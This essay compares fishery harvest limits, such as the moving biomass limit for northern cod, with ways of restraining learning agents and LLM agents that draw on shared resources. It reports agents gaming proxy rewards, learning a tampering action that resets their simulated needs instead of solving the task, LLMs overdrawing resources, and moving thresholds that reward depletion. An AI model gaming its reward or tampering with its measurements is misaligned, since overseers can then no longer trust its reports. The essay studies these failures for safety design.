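Some methods assume the worse case where the agent's knowledge is thin. Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, is for agents that learn from a fixed log of past decisions. A Q-value is the total reward an agent expects if it takes an action now and then follows its policy. The method adds this term to the usual prediction error that training minimises:

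$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)$$

The first part is close to the highest Q-value in each state, and the second is the average Q-value of the actions in the log. Training therefore lowers high estimates for actions the log does not contain. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' safety critic uses the same idea to overestimate danger.

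When a stock is falling, a method that lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions can be pessimistic about the wrong action. For example, a log might cover the first ten years of a fleet that caught its full 150 tonnes of cod every year, from a stock that could replace at most 125. Catching only 125 tonnes would be unfamiliar, so the method would lower its estimate for the smaller catch and leave its estimate for overfishing unchanged.

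Pessimism about growth works better. If an agent believes that the example stock's growth rate lies between 0.3 and 0.4 and plans for the lower figure, it sets the harvest rate at 0.15, the same as under the 75 per cent rule. If the growth rate is 0.3, the fleet takes the MSY for that rate, 7.5 thousand tonnes, from a stock of 50 thousand. But the agent guards only against the growth rates it considers, and a logistic model with any of those rates still has no level below which the stock cannot recover.

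Impact penalties discourage an agent from changing the world more than its task requires. In attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues developed, the agent has a set of auxiliary goals besides its own. It pays for any change in how well it could achieve them, compared with doing nothing for one step:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

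Here $Q_i$ is the value the agent could attain on auxiliary goal $i$, $\varnothing$ is the option of doing nothing, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the auxiliary value is the stock left in the sea, in thousands of tonnes. A stock of 50 can replace a catch of 10 every year, but not a catch of 11. The penalties for these catches are $10\lambda$ and $11\lambda$. An agent that maximises each year's catch minus the penalty takes as much as it can when $\lambda$ is below 1 and stops fishing when $\lambda$ is above 1, so no value of $\lambda$ makes it prefer a catch of 10 to all others. An auxiliary value that counted future catches would work better near a point of no return, where taking one more tonne greatly reduces future catches, provided the agent had learned that the point was there.

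Comparing each step with inaction also resets the baseline every time. If a test forbids any step from reducing the stock by more than 1 per cent, an agent can pass it 92 times in a row and still take the stock from 50 to below the limit of 20. An agent that acts once a day, as a recommender system might, would do this in three months. A test catches this kind of decline only if it compares the stock with a fixed level, as a biomass limit does.

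### When a proxy stops helping

All these methods limit how far an agent pursues its reward. The right limit depends on how the reward differs from what the designer wants. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens to learning agents in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They generated many small decision problems, such as grids with a goal and a cliff. For each problem, they drew a "true" reward and a series of proxies that resembled it to varying degrees. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and tracked the true reward. In 19.3 per cent of experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

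In the example fishery, the true reward also rises and then falls as the proxy increases. The proxy is this year's catch from a stock of 50 thousand tonnes, and the true reward is the long-run catch. Raising the harvest rate from 0.1 to 0.2 increases this year's catch from 5 to 10 thousand tonnes and the long-run catch from 7.5 to 10. Raising it to 0.3 increases this year's catch to 15 but reduces the long-run catch to 7.5.

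Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop geometrically. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure $\eta$, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible lists form a solid with flat faces. Inside the solid, moving straight towards more proxy reward also raises the true reward, as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

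Their stopping rule needs an upper bound $\theta$ on that angle. Training stops at the first step where

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert$$

The left side is the gain in proxy reward $J_1$ per unit of change in the policy, and $\lVert R_1 \rVert$ is the size of the proxy reward. When the gain gets this small, some possible true reward within the angle $\theta$ could be falling.

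The rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but the average loss of true reward ranged from 10 per cent in randomly generated problems to 44 per cent in the cliff problems, compared with a 6 per cent loss from fishing at three-quarters of the MSY rate. The losses arise because the rule stops training when the worst reward in the range would start to fall, even if most of the others would have kept rising. If the true angle is larger than $\theta$, the agent can still do as badly as one with no stopping rule.

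*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI, so developers need a principled limit on how hard they optimise it. This is consistent with the stopping rule, which requires a known bound on the angle. For a fishery, that bound would have to come from knowledge of how the stock regrows, which a manager also needs to calculate the MSY.

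### A shorter horizon

Making an agent short-sighted is another way to restrain it. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, agents that discounted the future heavily suffered slightly smaller drops, although the discount factor explained only about half a per cent of the variation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) favours short-sighted training because an agent has no incentive to learn long schemes for gaming its reward if training ignores everything beyond a certain time.

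For a renewable stock, this removes the reason to conserve, so the agent does best by catching everything at once, as with heavy discounting in the cod example.

DeepMind's researchers pair the short horizon with feedback from an overseer who approves or rejects the agent's actions. In a fishery, the overseer could approve catches according to a harvest control rule, which would give the agent a reason to leave fish in the sea even if it doesn't plan ahead itself. The safety of the stock would then depend on the overseer's foresight.

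They also consider agents that optimise less strongly, but expect the loss of performance to be too large. The 75 per cent rule sacrifices little yield because long-run yield is nearly flat around its maximum, but many tasks have no such plateau. Even fishery yield has no plateau over a short period, as the ten-year cod episodes showed.

Agents can also act short-sightedly without anyone intending it. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put four copies of a language model in charge of households that shared an energy reserve. The reserve regrew along a logistic curve, each agent had to keep its own electricity supply going, and the agents could not communicate. The three models tested, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, all preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its peak regrowth. When demand was 20 per cent above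 peak regrowth, the agents could have reduced it, but their early requests averaged 1.21 times peak regrowth, and the reserve fell below its most productive level by rounds five to seven.

The researchers calculated that even self-interested optimisers would have sustained the reserve at a discount factor of 0.95. The models behaved like optimisers that gave later service less weight. This resemblance does not establish why they depleted the reserve, since agents that misjudged the regrowth or one another's requests might produce the same pattern.

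### Language models asked to leave enough

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether a single language model could harvest sustainably over 100 steps. The resource can hold 20 units. If the model leaves $L$ units after a harvest, the next step starts with $(L+1)^{1.1}$ units, up to that maximum. The largest steady harvest is about 5.8 units a step, taken from a full stock, while taking everything each time yields 1 unit a step. The model saw the stock, its past actions and its rewards, which included a penalty for erratic harvests.

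GPT-4o mini tended to let the stock fill up and then harvest too little. In one run it ended by cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units from a full stock, about half of what it could have taken. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, which slowed regrowth, although Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that it did not deplete the stock completely.

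The more alarming failures came in tests of homeostasis, the task of keeping a quantity near a target. Both models mostly managed one quantity, but with two independent quantities they often behaved sensibly for tens of steps, then pushed one far past its target and usually did not recover. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept raising its dose by 5 units at a time and finished almost 11,000 above a target of 100. By the test's formula, it was then losing over 100,000 points a step to gain about 300.

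Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes, including a tendency to copy recent actions and training that adds up separate goals linearly. They published examples but no failure rates, so it is unclear how often these runs occur. The February 2026 version of their paper covers only the same two models, both from 2024. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents eight grid-based environments on related themes, including the depletion of shared resources.

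*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that groups of GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 agents sharing a simulated fishery kept the stock alive for the full 12 months, while groups of GPT-4o mini or the Llama models it tested usually collapsed it within two months. The groups that failed typically took more than 70 per cent of the fish in their first harvest.

Current models also understand simulated ecosystems fairly well. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes a game where the player must work out a food web and stock it with species. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 58 points over its attempts, close to the best human player's 60. But the game does not reward depleting anything, so it tests understanding more than restraint. The energy experiment tested restraint in models from 2026, though not the most capable ones, and they still overdrew the reserve.

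### A softer objective or a hard limit

Pihlakas recommends objectives that contain a notion of "enough". *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential* describes actively avoiding "too much" as a stricter principle than mild optimisation. Objectives with diminishing returns, like the risk-averse score in the walleye study, are a gentler version.

Whether "enough" protects a stock depends on whether the designer applies it to the catch or to the size of the stock. An agent whose objective is to catch 11 thousand tonnes and no more is following a fixed quota, and it destroys the example stock even though it never tries to exceed that amount. An agent whose objective is to keep the stock near 62.5 thousand tonnes has to catch less whenever the stock shrinks. This second objective is a target reference point, and it requires an estimate of the stock, which the fixed quota does not.

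A large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty in a soft objective. A hard limit avoids this problem, but it has no effect until the agent reaches it, and the agent may treat everything up to it as permitted. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) compared caps with prices for language-model agents that drew on a common resource. With GPT-4.1 Mini, efficiency was 0.83 without any rule, 0.90 with a cap the agents could see, 0.96 with a hidden cap and 0.97 with a price that rose with congestion. When agents needed less than 30 units, they requested exactly the cap in 16 of 256 cases if they could see it and in 2 if they could not. The efficiency comparison was post hoc and covers one small model, so it is weak evidence for prices over caps. Setting a high enough price for a stock with a point of no return also requires knowing how much harm its loss would do.

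Fisheries can use both a cautious target and a limit. In 2010, the fisheries scientist Rainer Froese and colleagues proposed a rule that aims for a stock 30 per cent above the MSY level, with catches at 91 per cent of the MSY. Catches fall steeply once the stock drops below the MSY level and stop at half of it. For the example stock, the target is 65 thousand tonnes, with a catch of 9.1 thousand tonnes. Catches are cut when the stock falls below 50 thousand tonnes, and the fishery closes below 25 thousand. Froese and colleagues calculated that the rule could have prevented the collapse of North Sea herring in the 1970s. Besides a lower fishing rate, WKNEWREF recommended that the biomass limit always lie above the threshold for depensation, if one exists and scientists can estimate it.

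A learning agent could have the same combination, with an objective that favours a stock of 65 and a filter that blocks any harvest when the stock is below 25. Both parts fail if the agent can change the reading of the stock. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to find a key and open a door, and also rewarded them for relieving simulated needs, with this second reward capped at 0.75 per episode. Without a way to tamper, agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs. When they had an action that reset their needs, they learned it in 2 of 80, although solving the task would have given more reward than any amount of tampering. A penalty of 0.01 for each use of the action barely helped, with 3 successes in 20 runs, but with a penalty of 0.1, agents learned the task in every run.

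## How limits have performed, and how they get moved

When a stock nears its limit, managers can cut the catch or lower the limit. Many fisheries have now had reference points long enough to show which their managers chose. Stocks under intensive management have mostly done well, though limits are only part of the reason. For northern cod, the limit fell by more than 70 per cent between 2018 and 2026.

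### The record of managed fisheries

*Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn, Amoroso and colleagues, 2020) compiles trends for scientifically assessed fish stocks, which supply about half of the reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached proposed target levels. Compared with the assessed stocks, regions with less-developed management had harvest rates about three times as high and stocks about half as abundant.

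The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Review of the State of World Marine Fishery Resources 2025*, which covers more of the world's fisheries, classed 35.5 per cent of 2,570 stocks as overfished. Fleets were fishing about 93 per cent of stocks sustainably in the Northeast Pacific, but only 35 per cent in the Mediterranean and Black Sea.

In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024) compared original estimates of stock size in 230 fisheries with later estimates for the same year. The original estimates were generally too high for overfished stocks, so the errors are worst for the stocks that most need a limit. Many reported recoveries shrank or vanished in the later estimates. Allowing for this bias, the researchers calculated that 85 per cent more stocks than currently recognised have probably fallen below a tenth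 of their historical maximum. They treated the later estimates as more accurate, which isn't always true.

Simulations avoid that problem because the true stock is known. ICES's WKREF1 workshop simulated 68 stocks under several rules. The ICES rule was the least robust of these when the assumptions about recruitment failed, probably because ICES derives its limit from the relationship between spawners and young fish, so a mistake about that relationship also misplaces the limit.

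### How much credit limits deserve

Intensively managed regions have surveys, quotas and inspectors as well as limits, so Hilborn and colleagues' comparison between regions cannot separate the effect of limits from the effects of the other measures. A limit can help a stock only by changing the catch. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare fisheries with and without a limit that had similar quotas and enforcement.

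Canada closed the northern cod fishery in 1992 and shut a smaller inshore fishery in 2003. Fishing mortality has been below 0.05 since 2004, but the stock had no limit until 2010, so the limit cannot explain why fishing fell so low.

The limit may have helped to keep fishing low afterwards, but it did not prevent increases. Canadian policy requires catches to be as low as possible while a stock is below its limit, in the critical zone. The reported cod catch nonetheless rose from 4,436 tonnes in 2015 to 12,881 tonnes in 2017, when the stock was at about half its limit. These figures leave out most recreational fishing, which anglers do not have to report. *Assessment of the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J3KL* (Regular, Skanes and colleagues, 2025) estimates from returned tags that the recreational catch averaged about 30 per cent of reported catches between 1997 and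 2018.

A small catch does not always mean a low harvest rate. Another Canadian cod stock, off south-western Nova Scotia, had record-low landings of 466 tonnes in 2024–25. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) estimated its spawning stock at 2,666 tonnes, or 24 per cent of the limit. The landings equalled about 17 per cent of that stock, and the 660-tonne quota would have allowed 25 per cent.

### How northern cod left the critical zone

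In 2010 Canadian scientists set northern cod's limit at the average spawning stock of the 1980s, the last period when the stock had produced moderate numbers of young. Managers asked for a review after the stock grew, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Evaluation of the Biomass Limit Reference Point for Northern Cod* (2019) kept the limit, at about 850,000 tonnes.

The review also set out what evidence would justify lowering a limit. Under Canadian guidelines, scientists should generally lower one only if a change in the stock's productivity is well understood and irreversible, and the environment's capacity to support the stock has changed. They may estimate a reference point from a poor period alone only if they expect that better conditions will never return. The review found good and bad years since the mid-1990s, but no prolonged decline in productivity.

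By 2023 the scientists had a model that went back to 1954 instead of 1983, and they considered two main replacements for the 1980s average. One was the spawning stock that produces half the maximum number of young. The other was Canada's usual default, 40 per cent of the MSY biomass.

Regular, who worked on the new model, recommended the limit based on young fish because its estimates were more stable. Those estimates varied by 48 thousand tonnes across three models with different assumptions about natural deaths, compared with about 260 thousand for the MSY-based limit. The choice of years had an even larger effect in one model, where using a different period's conditions changed the MSY biomass by about a million tonnes and the MSY-based limit by 400 thousand.

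The October 2023 review chose the MSY-based limit anyway. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) explains that the alternative counts only how many young each spawner produces. The MSY calculation also counts how much each young fish later adds to the spawning stock. The review settled which years to use by averaging conditions over the whole period since 1954.

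The scientists had previously estimated the 2021 stock at 411 thousand tonnes, or 52 per cent of the old limit. The new model's estimate was slightly lower, at 368 thousand tonnes, but this was 116 per cent of the new limit. According to the review, the stock's status had improved because the limit was lower, not because there were more cod.

The change had legal consequences. According to the Northern Cod Working Group (2023), Canadian law requires a rebuilding plan only when a stock is at or below its limit. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Terms of Reference* for the review note that the department was preparing such a plan because the stock was below its limit. This does not show that the scientists lowered the limit to avoid a plan.

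### The limit in tonnes

Each assessment gives the spawning stock both in tonnes and relative to the limit, so dividing the first figure by the second gives the limit. In Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Stock Assessment of Northern cod (NAFO Divisions 2J3KL) in 2018* (2018), for example, the stock was 315 thousand tonnes, or 37 per cent of the limit, so the limit was about 851 thousand tonnes. The table also uses the department's *Stock assessment of Northern cod (NAFO Divisions 2J3KL) in 2019* (2019) and *Stock assessment of Northern cod (NAFO Divisions 2J3KL) in 2021* (2022), the 2023 review, and the three assessments since then.

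| Assessment | Spawning stock, thousand tonnes | Stock divided by limit | Limit, thousand tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 315 | 0.37 | 851 |
| 2019 | 398 | 0.48 | 829 |
| 2021 | 411 | 0.52 | 790 |
| 2023 review (stock in 2021) | 368 | 1.16 | 317 |
| 2024 | 342 | 1.24 | 276 |
| 2025 | 524 | 2.02 | 259 |
| 2026 | 542 | 2.28 | 238 |

The 2023 review lowered the limit by 60 per cent. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) describes the old limit as only "roughly 40% higher" than the new one, which does not match the tonnages. This may be a slip, because the new limit was about 40 per cent of the old one.

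Between the 2021 and 2026 assessments, the ratio of stock to limit rose by a factor of 4.4, because the estimated stock grew by a factor of 1.3 and the limit fell by a factor of 3.3. The 2026 stock is 69 per cent of the 2021 limit, so it would still be in the critical zone if the limit had not changed.

### From reopening to a quota of 59,000 tonnes

Canada lifted the moratorium in 2024 and set a commercial quota of 18,947 tonnes. That year's assessment had estimated a 22 per cent chance that the stock was still in the critical zone. It projected that this chance would rise to 42 per cent by 2027 even without fishing, and found no catch level at which the stock was more likely to grow than shrink.

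In September 2025 the department set the boundary of the healthy zone at 80 per cent of the MSY biomass, which the stock already exceeded. The environmental group Oceans North objected in *New DFO definitions don’t mean Northern cod population is healthy* (2025) that the new boundary was 270 thousand tonnes below the old *limit*. This is consistent with the table, where twice the 2025 limit is 518 thousand tonnes and the old limit is 790 thousand. A stock of 600 thousand tonnes would have counted as seriously depleted in 2021 and healthy in 2025.

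Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach* set a commercial quota of 59,000 tonnes, about three times the quota at reopening. The 2026 assessment rated the stock healthy, with a 70 per cent chance of being above the boundary. But the department's scientists warned in the same document that lowering the limit had tended to improve the stock's apparent status more than the change in biomass justified.

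The warning concerns the gradual revisions made with each update. Since 2024, these have mattered less than the growth of the stock, which rose by an estimated 58 per cent while the limit fell by 14 per cent. The 2023 change of definition had a far larger effect.

The scientists project only a 5 per cent chance that the stock will be in the critical zone in 2029 if total catches are 64,301 tonnes a year, somewhat above the new commercial quota. If the limit were 790 thousand tonnes, however, the stock would already be in that zone. The stock also has no agreed target or maximum fishing rate, so no harvest control rule links the quota to the estimated size of the stock.

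### The case for the lower limit

The old limit was based on little evidence. In the model used until 2023, the stock had produced few young at sizes below 400 thousand tonnes and moderate numbers at about 850 thousand, with no observations between 400 and 800 thousand. Reproduction could have become impaired anywhere in that range. Setting the limit at the top of the range was cautious, but it may have been twice as high as necessary.

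The 2023 model added nearly 30 years of catch and tagging data, surveys of young cod, and an index of capelin. The critics accepted this work at the time. An Oceans North representative attended the review, and the group's *New Science for Depleted Northern Cod Stock Highlights Importance of Evidence-based Management* (2023) called updating models with new data an important part of evidence-based management.

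Regular and colleagues estimate that the cod stock's spawning biomass rose from 26 thousand tonnes in 2005 to 451 thousand in 2017. The 2026 limit is about nine times the 2005 biomass, so cod have already recovered from far below it. This is good evidence that the lower limit is above any level from which the stock could not recover, at least under the conditions of those years. It is weaker evidence that the limit marks where serious harm begins, because the stock took more than two decades after the collapse to return to that size.

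Some of the evidence on young fish is less reassuring. The 2026 assessment puts the number of cod in their first year at about 80 per cent of the pre-collapse average, while the 2021 assessment put two-year-olds at 25 per cent of their 1980s level. The two figures cover different ages and baseline periods, and they suggest very different conclusions about whether the stock's ability to produce young is impaired. The 2023 review also noted that a neighbouring cod stock, unlike northern cod, shows signs of depensation.

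The fishers' union, FFAW-Unifor, argued that the scientists were still too pessimistic. Its statement *2J3KL Cod Assessment Highlights DFO’s Failure to Predict Stock Status* (2025) described the stock as thriving and criticised the department for predicting a decline. The next assessment gave the union some support, with an estimated 21 per cent increase in the stock between 2025 and 2026.

Regular's paper reports how much the estimates of the rejected limit varied, but not the estimates themselves, so it doesn't show whether the stock would also have left the critical zone under that limit.

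### Why worse conditions can lower a limit

Scientists can calculate a reference point once from long-term conditions and leave it fixed, or they can use a dynamic reference point, which they recalculate as conditions change. Northern cod's limit combines the two approaches, because scientists base it on averages since 1954 but re-estimate those averages at each assessment.

When more fish die of natural causes, an MSY-based limit falls. To see why, add a natural death rate $m$ to the growth of the example stock:

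$$rB\left(1 - \frac{B}{K}\right) - mB = (r - m)B\left(1 - \frac{B}{K(1 - m/r)}\right)$$

This is the same logistic curve with a lower growth rate, $r - m$, and a lower carrying capacity, $K(1 - m/r)$. With $r = 0.4$, $K = 100$ and $m = 0.1$, the carrying capacity drops from 100 to 75 thousand tonnes and the MSY biomass from 50 to 37.5 thousand. A limit set at 40 per cent of the MSY biomass falls from 20 to 15 thousand. A stock of 18 thousand tonnes therefore goes from 90 to 120 per cent of its limit, even though it now grows more slowly.

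Fisheries and Oceans Canada's 2024 assessment described this effect for northern cod and advised watching for rises in natural mortality, because such rises make the same number of fish look healthier. Besides natural mortality, the 2026 assessment lists changes in fish weights, age at maturity and the ages of fish caught as causes of the revisions.

A fixed limit can be unreasonable if the change is permanent. If $m$ rose to 0.35, the example stock would settle at 12.5 thousand tonnes even without fishing, so a fixed limit of 20 thousand would close the fishery permanently. In this case, the closure would give up little catch, since the MSY would be only about 160 tonnes a year.

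Updating the fishing rate has the opposite effect from updating the limit. With $m = 0.1$, the MSY harvest rate falls from 0.2 to 0.15, so the fleet has to take a smaller share of the stock. The old rate would hold the stock at 25 thousand tonnes, with a catch of 5 thousand a year, while the updated rate would hold it at 37.5 thousand, with a catch of 5.6 thousand. This supports Regular's proposal to keep a stable limit based on young fish and use up-to-date MSY estimates for short-term catch advice. The advice then becomes more cautious in bad times, and the limit doesn't move down with the stock.

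A dynamic limit is most dangerous when the stock has a size below which it cannot recover. If cod need a certain density to find mates, that density will not necessarily fall when more of them are starving. A limit that is lowered as productivity falls could end up below the density they need.

### Stock estimates that changed by half

The stock estimates have changed even more than the recent limits. The table shows estimates from three successive assessments for the same years, in thousands of tonnes of spawning fish. The middle column comes from Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025).

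| Year | 2024 assessment | 2025 assessment | 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 462 | 541 | 284 |
| 2023 | 425 | 496 | 291 |
| 2024 | 342 | 444 | 338 |
| 2025 | – | 524 | 449 |

When Canada reopened the fishery, the stock seemed to have shrunk by a quarter in two years. The 2026 assessment shows that it grew by about a fifth over the same period, from a much lower starting point.

The stock estimate for 2022 fell by a factor of 1.9 between the 2025 and 2026 assessments. The 2025 assessment had given it a 95 per cent range of 433 to 677 thousand tonnes, which corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 0.11. With that $\sigma$, the ICES formula gives a buffer of only 21 per cent above the limit. The 2025 assessment had also reported a suspicion that its model was underestimating the stock.

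The revision followed a decision to leave out all tag data from 2020 onwards. Scientists release tagged cod and use the share of tags that fishers send back to help estimate how hard the fleet is fishing. If the fleet lands a known catch but returns few tags, the model treats the catch as a small share of a large stock. Catches rose after the reopening, but tag returns did not. The scientists could not explain this, so they excluded the data as an interim measure. Fishers may have become less likely to report tags, in which case a change in the fleet's behaviour would have made the stock look larger.

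### Thresholds learned from the agent's own data

A learning agent's cost threshold can drift in the same way if its designers re-estimate what is normal from data gathered while the agent is running. Once the agent has depleted the stock, the new data reflect that depletion, and the depleted state falls within the new threshold.

Suppose the example stock has been at 50 thousand tonnes for ten years. A designer sets the limit at 80 per cent of the average stock over the previous ten years and updates it every year. If the agent always harvests down to the limit, it never violates its constraint, but the stock and the limit fall together to 40 thousand tonnes in the first year, 36 thousand in the fifth, 30 thousand in the tenth and 20 thousand in the twentieth.

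The moving limit can also reward depletion. In the first ten years, the agent catches 113 thousand tonnes, compared with 106 thousand if the limit had stayed at 40. After twenty years, its total catch is lower, at 198 thousand tonnes compared with 202 thousand under the fixed limit. Over ten-year episodes, depletion would again score higher, even if the agent had no intention of deceiving its designers. A longer averaging period slows the limit's movement but does not stop it. Northern cod's limit uses averages over some 70 years, nearly half of them since the collapse.

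Designers could reduce the problem by setting the threshold from data that predate the agent, or from a comparison group on which the agent never acts. Before lowering a threshold, they could also apply a version of the Canadian test, which would require evidence that the change is well understood and irreversible, and also that the agent did not cause it. If they lower the threshold, they can keep reporting performance against the old one. For northern cod in 2026, that would mean reporting the stock at both 228 per cent of the current limit and 69 per cent of the 2021 limit.

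Data collected before an agent was deployed may also describe a system that was already depleted. The 2019 review noted that northern cod might already have been depressed by 1962, when the longest series available at the time began. Similarly, a platform that takes its baseline from the year before it installed a new agent could be measuring users whose interest an earlier system had already reduced.

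## User attention as a stock

A limit on how far an agent may deplete its users' attention makes sense only if use reduces that attention, rest restores it, and both happen slowly enough that this month's messages affect next month's response. Several companies have run experiments on this with their own users, mostly on advertising, which interrupts people and is easy to count.

### How Google measured ad blindness

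Google's search advertising team wanted to know whether seeing many poor ads makes people less willing to click on any ad, an effect the team called ads blindness. An ordinary A/B test, which compares a group that gets a change with one that doesn't, detects this poorly. If one group sees twice as many ads, its number of clicks immediately differs from the other group's, and this difference hides a slow change in attitude.

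Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two ways around the problem. The first is to show one group of users the changed ads for months, then show that group and a control group identical ads. Any remaining difference in clicking must come from what users learned earlier, but this method gives no result until the treatment ends. The second adds a group that sees the changed ads for a single day, with new members every day. On any given day this group and the long-term group see the same ads, so comparing them tracks the change in attitude as it happens.

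Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at about the same rate each time. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, attribute both its rises and its falls to the quality of the ads that people had seen or clicked on before.

In response to these results, Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for each ad's long-term effect, and it later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut was good for both users and the business. Google built the long-term effect into its objective, so the change is closer to a cautious target than to a limit.

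### Twenty-one months of radio ads

Pandora, an American music streaming service, ran a longer experiment from June 2014 to April 2016. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports results for almost 35 million listeners. Pandora assigned nine groups, each with 1 per cent of all listeners, to three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. A control group of 10 per cent kept the usual four breaks with 1.5 ads. Everyone stayed in the same group throughout. Pandora could not always sell every slot, so the groups heard fewer ads than planned.

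| Group | Ads heard per hour | Listening in the final month (control = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest ads | 2.7 | 101.8 |
| Control | 3.6 | 100 |
| Most ads | 5.0 | 97.1 |

Each extra ad per hour reduced listening by about 2 per cent. The gap between the groups grew gradually and stabilised only after 12 to 15 months, at about three times what a one-month test would have shown. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later experiment with more than seven million Pandora users, in which listening again took over a year to settle.

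The slow decline is consistent with ads depleting a stock of attention, and the slow rise in the group with the fewest ads is consistent with that stock recovering. But Goli and colleagues offer other explanations for slow responses. Listeners may need months to notice a subtle change in the number of ads, and listening is a habit that takes time to build or break.

The effect was also small. Multiplying ads per hour by hours suggests that the group with the most ads still heard about a third more ads in total than the control group. If the straight line that Goli and colleagues fitted continued, total ads heard would peak at around 26 ads an hour, far beyond the range they tested. The experiment shows that more ads per hour reduce listening, but it does not show at what point they would start to reduce the total yield of ads heard. It probably understates the effect somewhat, because Pandora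 changed the ads only in its mobile apps, which accounted for about 80 per cent of listening.

### Facebook with fewer notifications and fewer ads

Facebook's analysts sent a group of users only a few notifications for a year. These users visited less at first, but their visits slowly recovered, and by the end of the year they were using Facebook more than people who received the usual number of notifications. A test that ended after a few weeks would have supported the opposite decision. The analysts attributed the gain to visits that people made without a prompt, so a shorter test would have measured the loss of prompted visits before unprompted visits had time to grow.

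Evidence from ads on Facebook suggests that attention is harder to deplete. For *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American users who installed a browser extension on their computers. For some of them, the extension hid ads, reducing the number they saw by 82 per cent. Their active time on Facebook rose by only 6 per cent over six weeks. If the usual ads had been wearing users down, their use should have kept rising as they recovered, but the effect on a broader index of engagement was no larger after 19 weeks.

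Nineteen weeks may be too short, since the effect on Pandora was still growing then. However, the two companies' results are similar in size. At Pandora's usual ad load, 10 per cent more ads reduced listening by about 0.8 per cent in the long run. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues put the comparable figure for Facebook below 1 per cent and cite a nine-year Facebook experiment that found 0.9 per cent.

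Some audiences react more strongly. Gwern, an online essayist, switched banner ads on and off in random two-day blocks for most of 2017 and estimated that they reduced the site's traffic by 9.7 per cent. Gwern had calculated beforehand that the largest acceptable loss was about 3 per cent. This limit served as a simple reference point, though exceeding it had a consequence for a website's owner rather than a fishing fleet. Two-day blocks would tend to miss slow depletion, because readers who have tired of the ads would also visit less on the days without them.

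### What rest restores

A platform draws on at least two stocks when it contacts a user. The user's tolerance falls with each interruption and recovers when interruptions stop. The user's habit grows with use and fades without it. Newport, in *Top Economists Study What Happens When You Stop Using Facebook*, summarises an experiment in which people deactivated their Facebook accounts. This freed an average of 60 minutes a day, and when the experiment ended the participants planned to use Facebook much less than before. A fish stock usually grows when its fishery is closed, but a platform that stops contacting its users entirely may lose them, and those users may be better off.

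The shape of recovery matters as well. In Saig and Rosenfeld's equation, let $z$ now be a user's responsiveness to notifications, where 1 is the level of someone who has had a long rest. Suppose that the recovery rate $g$ is 0.1 a week and that each notification removes 0.5 per cent of the remaining responsiveness. An alternative replaces the logistic growth term, $gz(1 - z)$, with $g(1 - z)$, so that recovery is fastest when the user is most tired. If a rested user opens one notification in ten, the two models settle at very different levels:

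| Notifications a week | Logistic recovery: responsiveness | Opens per 100 users | Fast recovery when tired: responsiveness | Opens per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 38 | 0.80 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.67 | 67 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 100 |

In the logistic model, an agent with a long enough horizon would stop at 10 notifications a week to maximize its own reward. In the other model, more notifications always produce more opens, however irritated people become, so an agent rewarded for opens never has a reason to hold back. A limit would then have to override the reward, whereas in the logistic model it mainly guards against mistakes and short-sightedness.

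Google's exponential curves resemble the second model, but they don't distinguish it from the first, because a logistic stock also moves almost exponentially towards its new level when the change is small. Google found that showing fewer mobile ads benefited its business, which suggests that heavy use can reduce the total yield. That cannot happen in the second model. Neither model includes people who leave for good.

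### Limits that platforms already use

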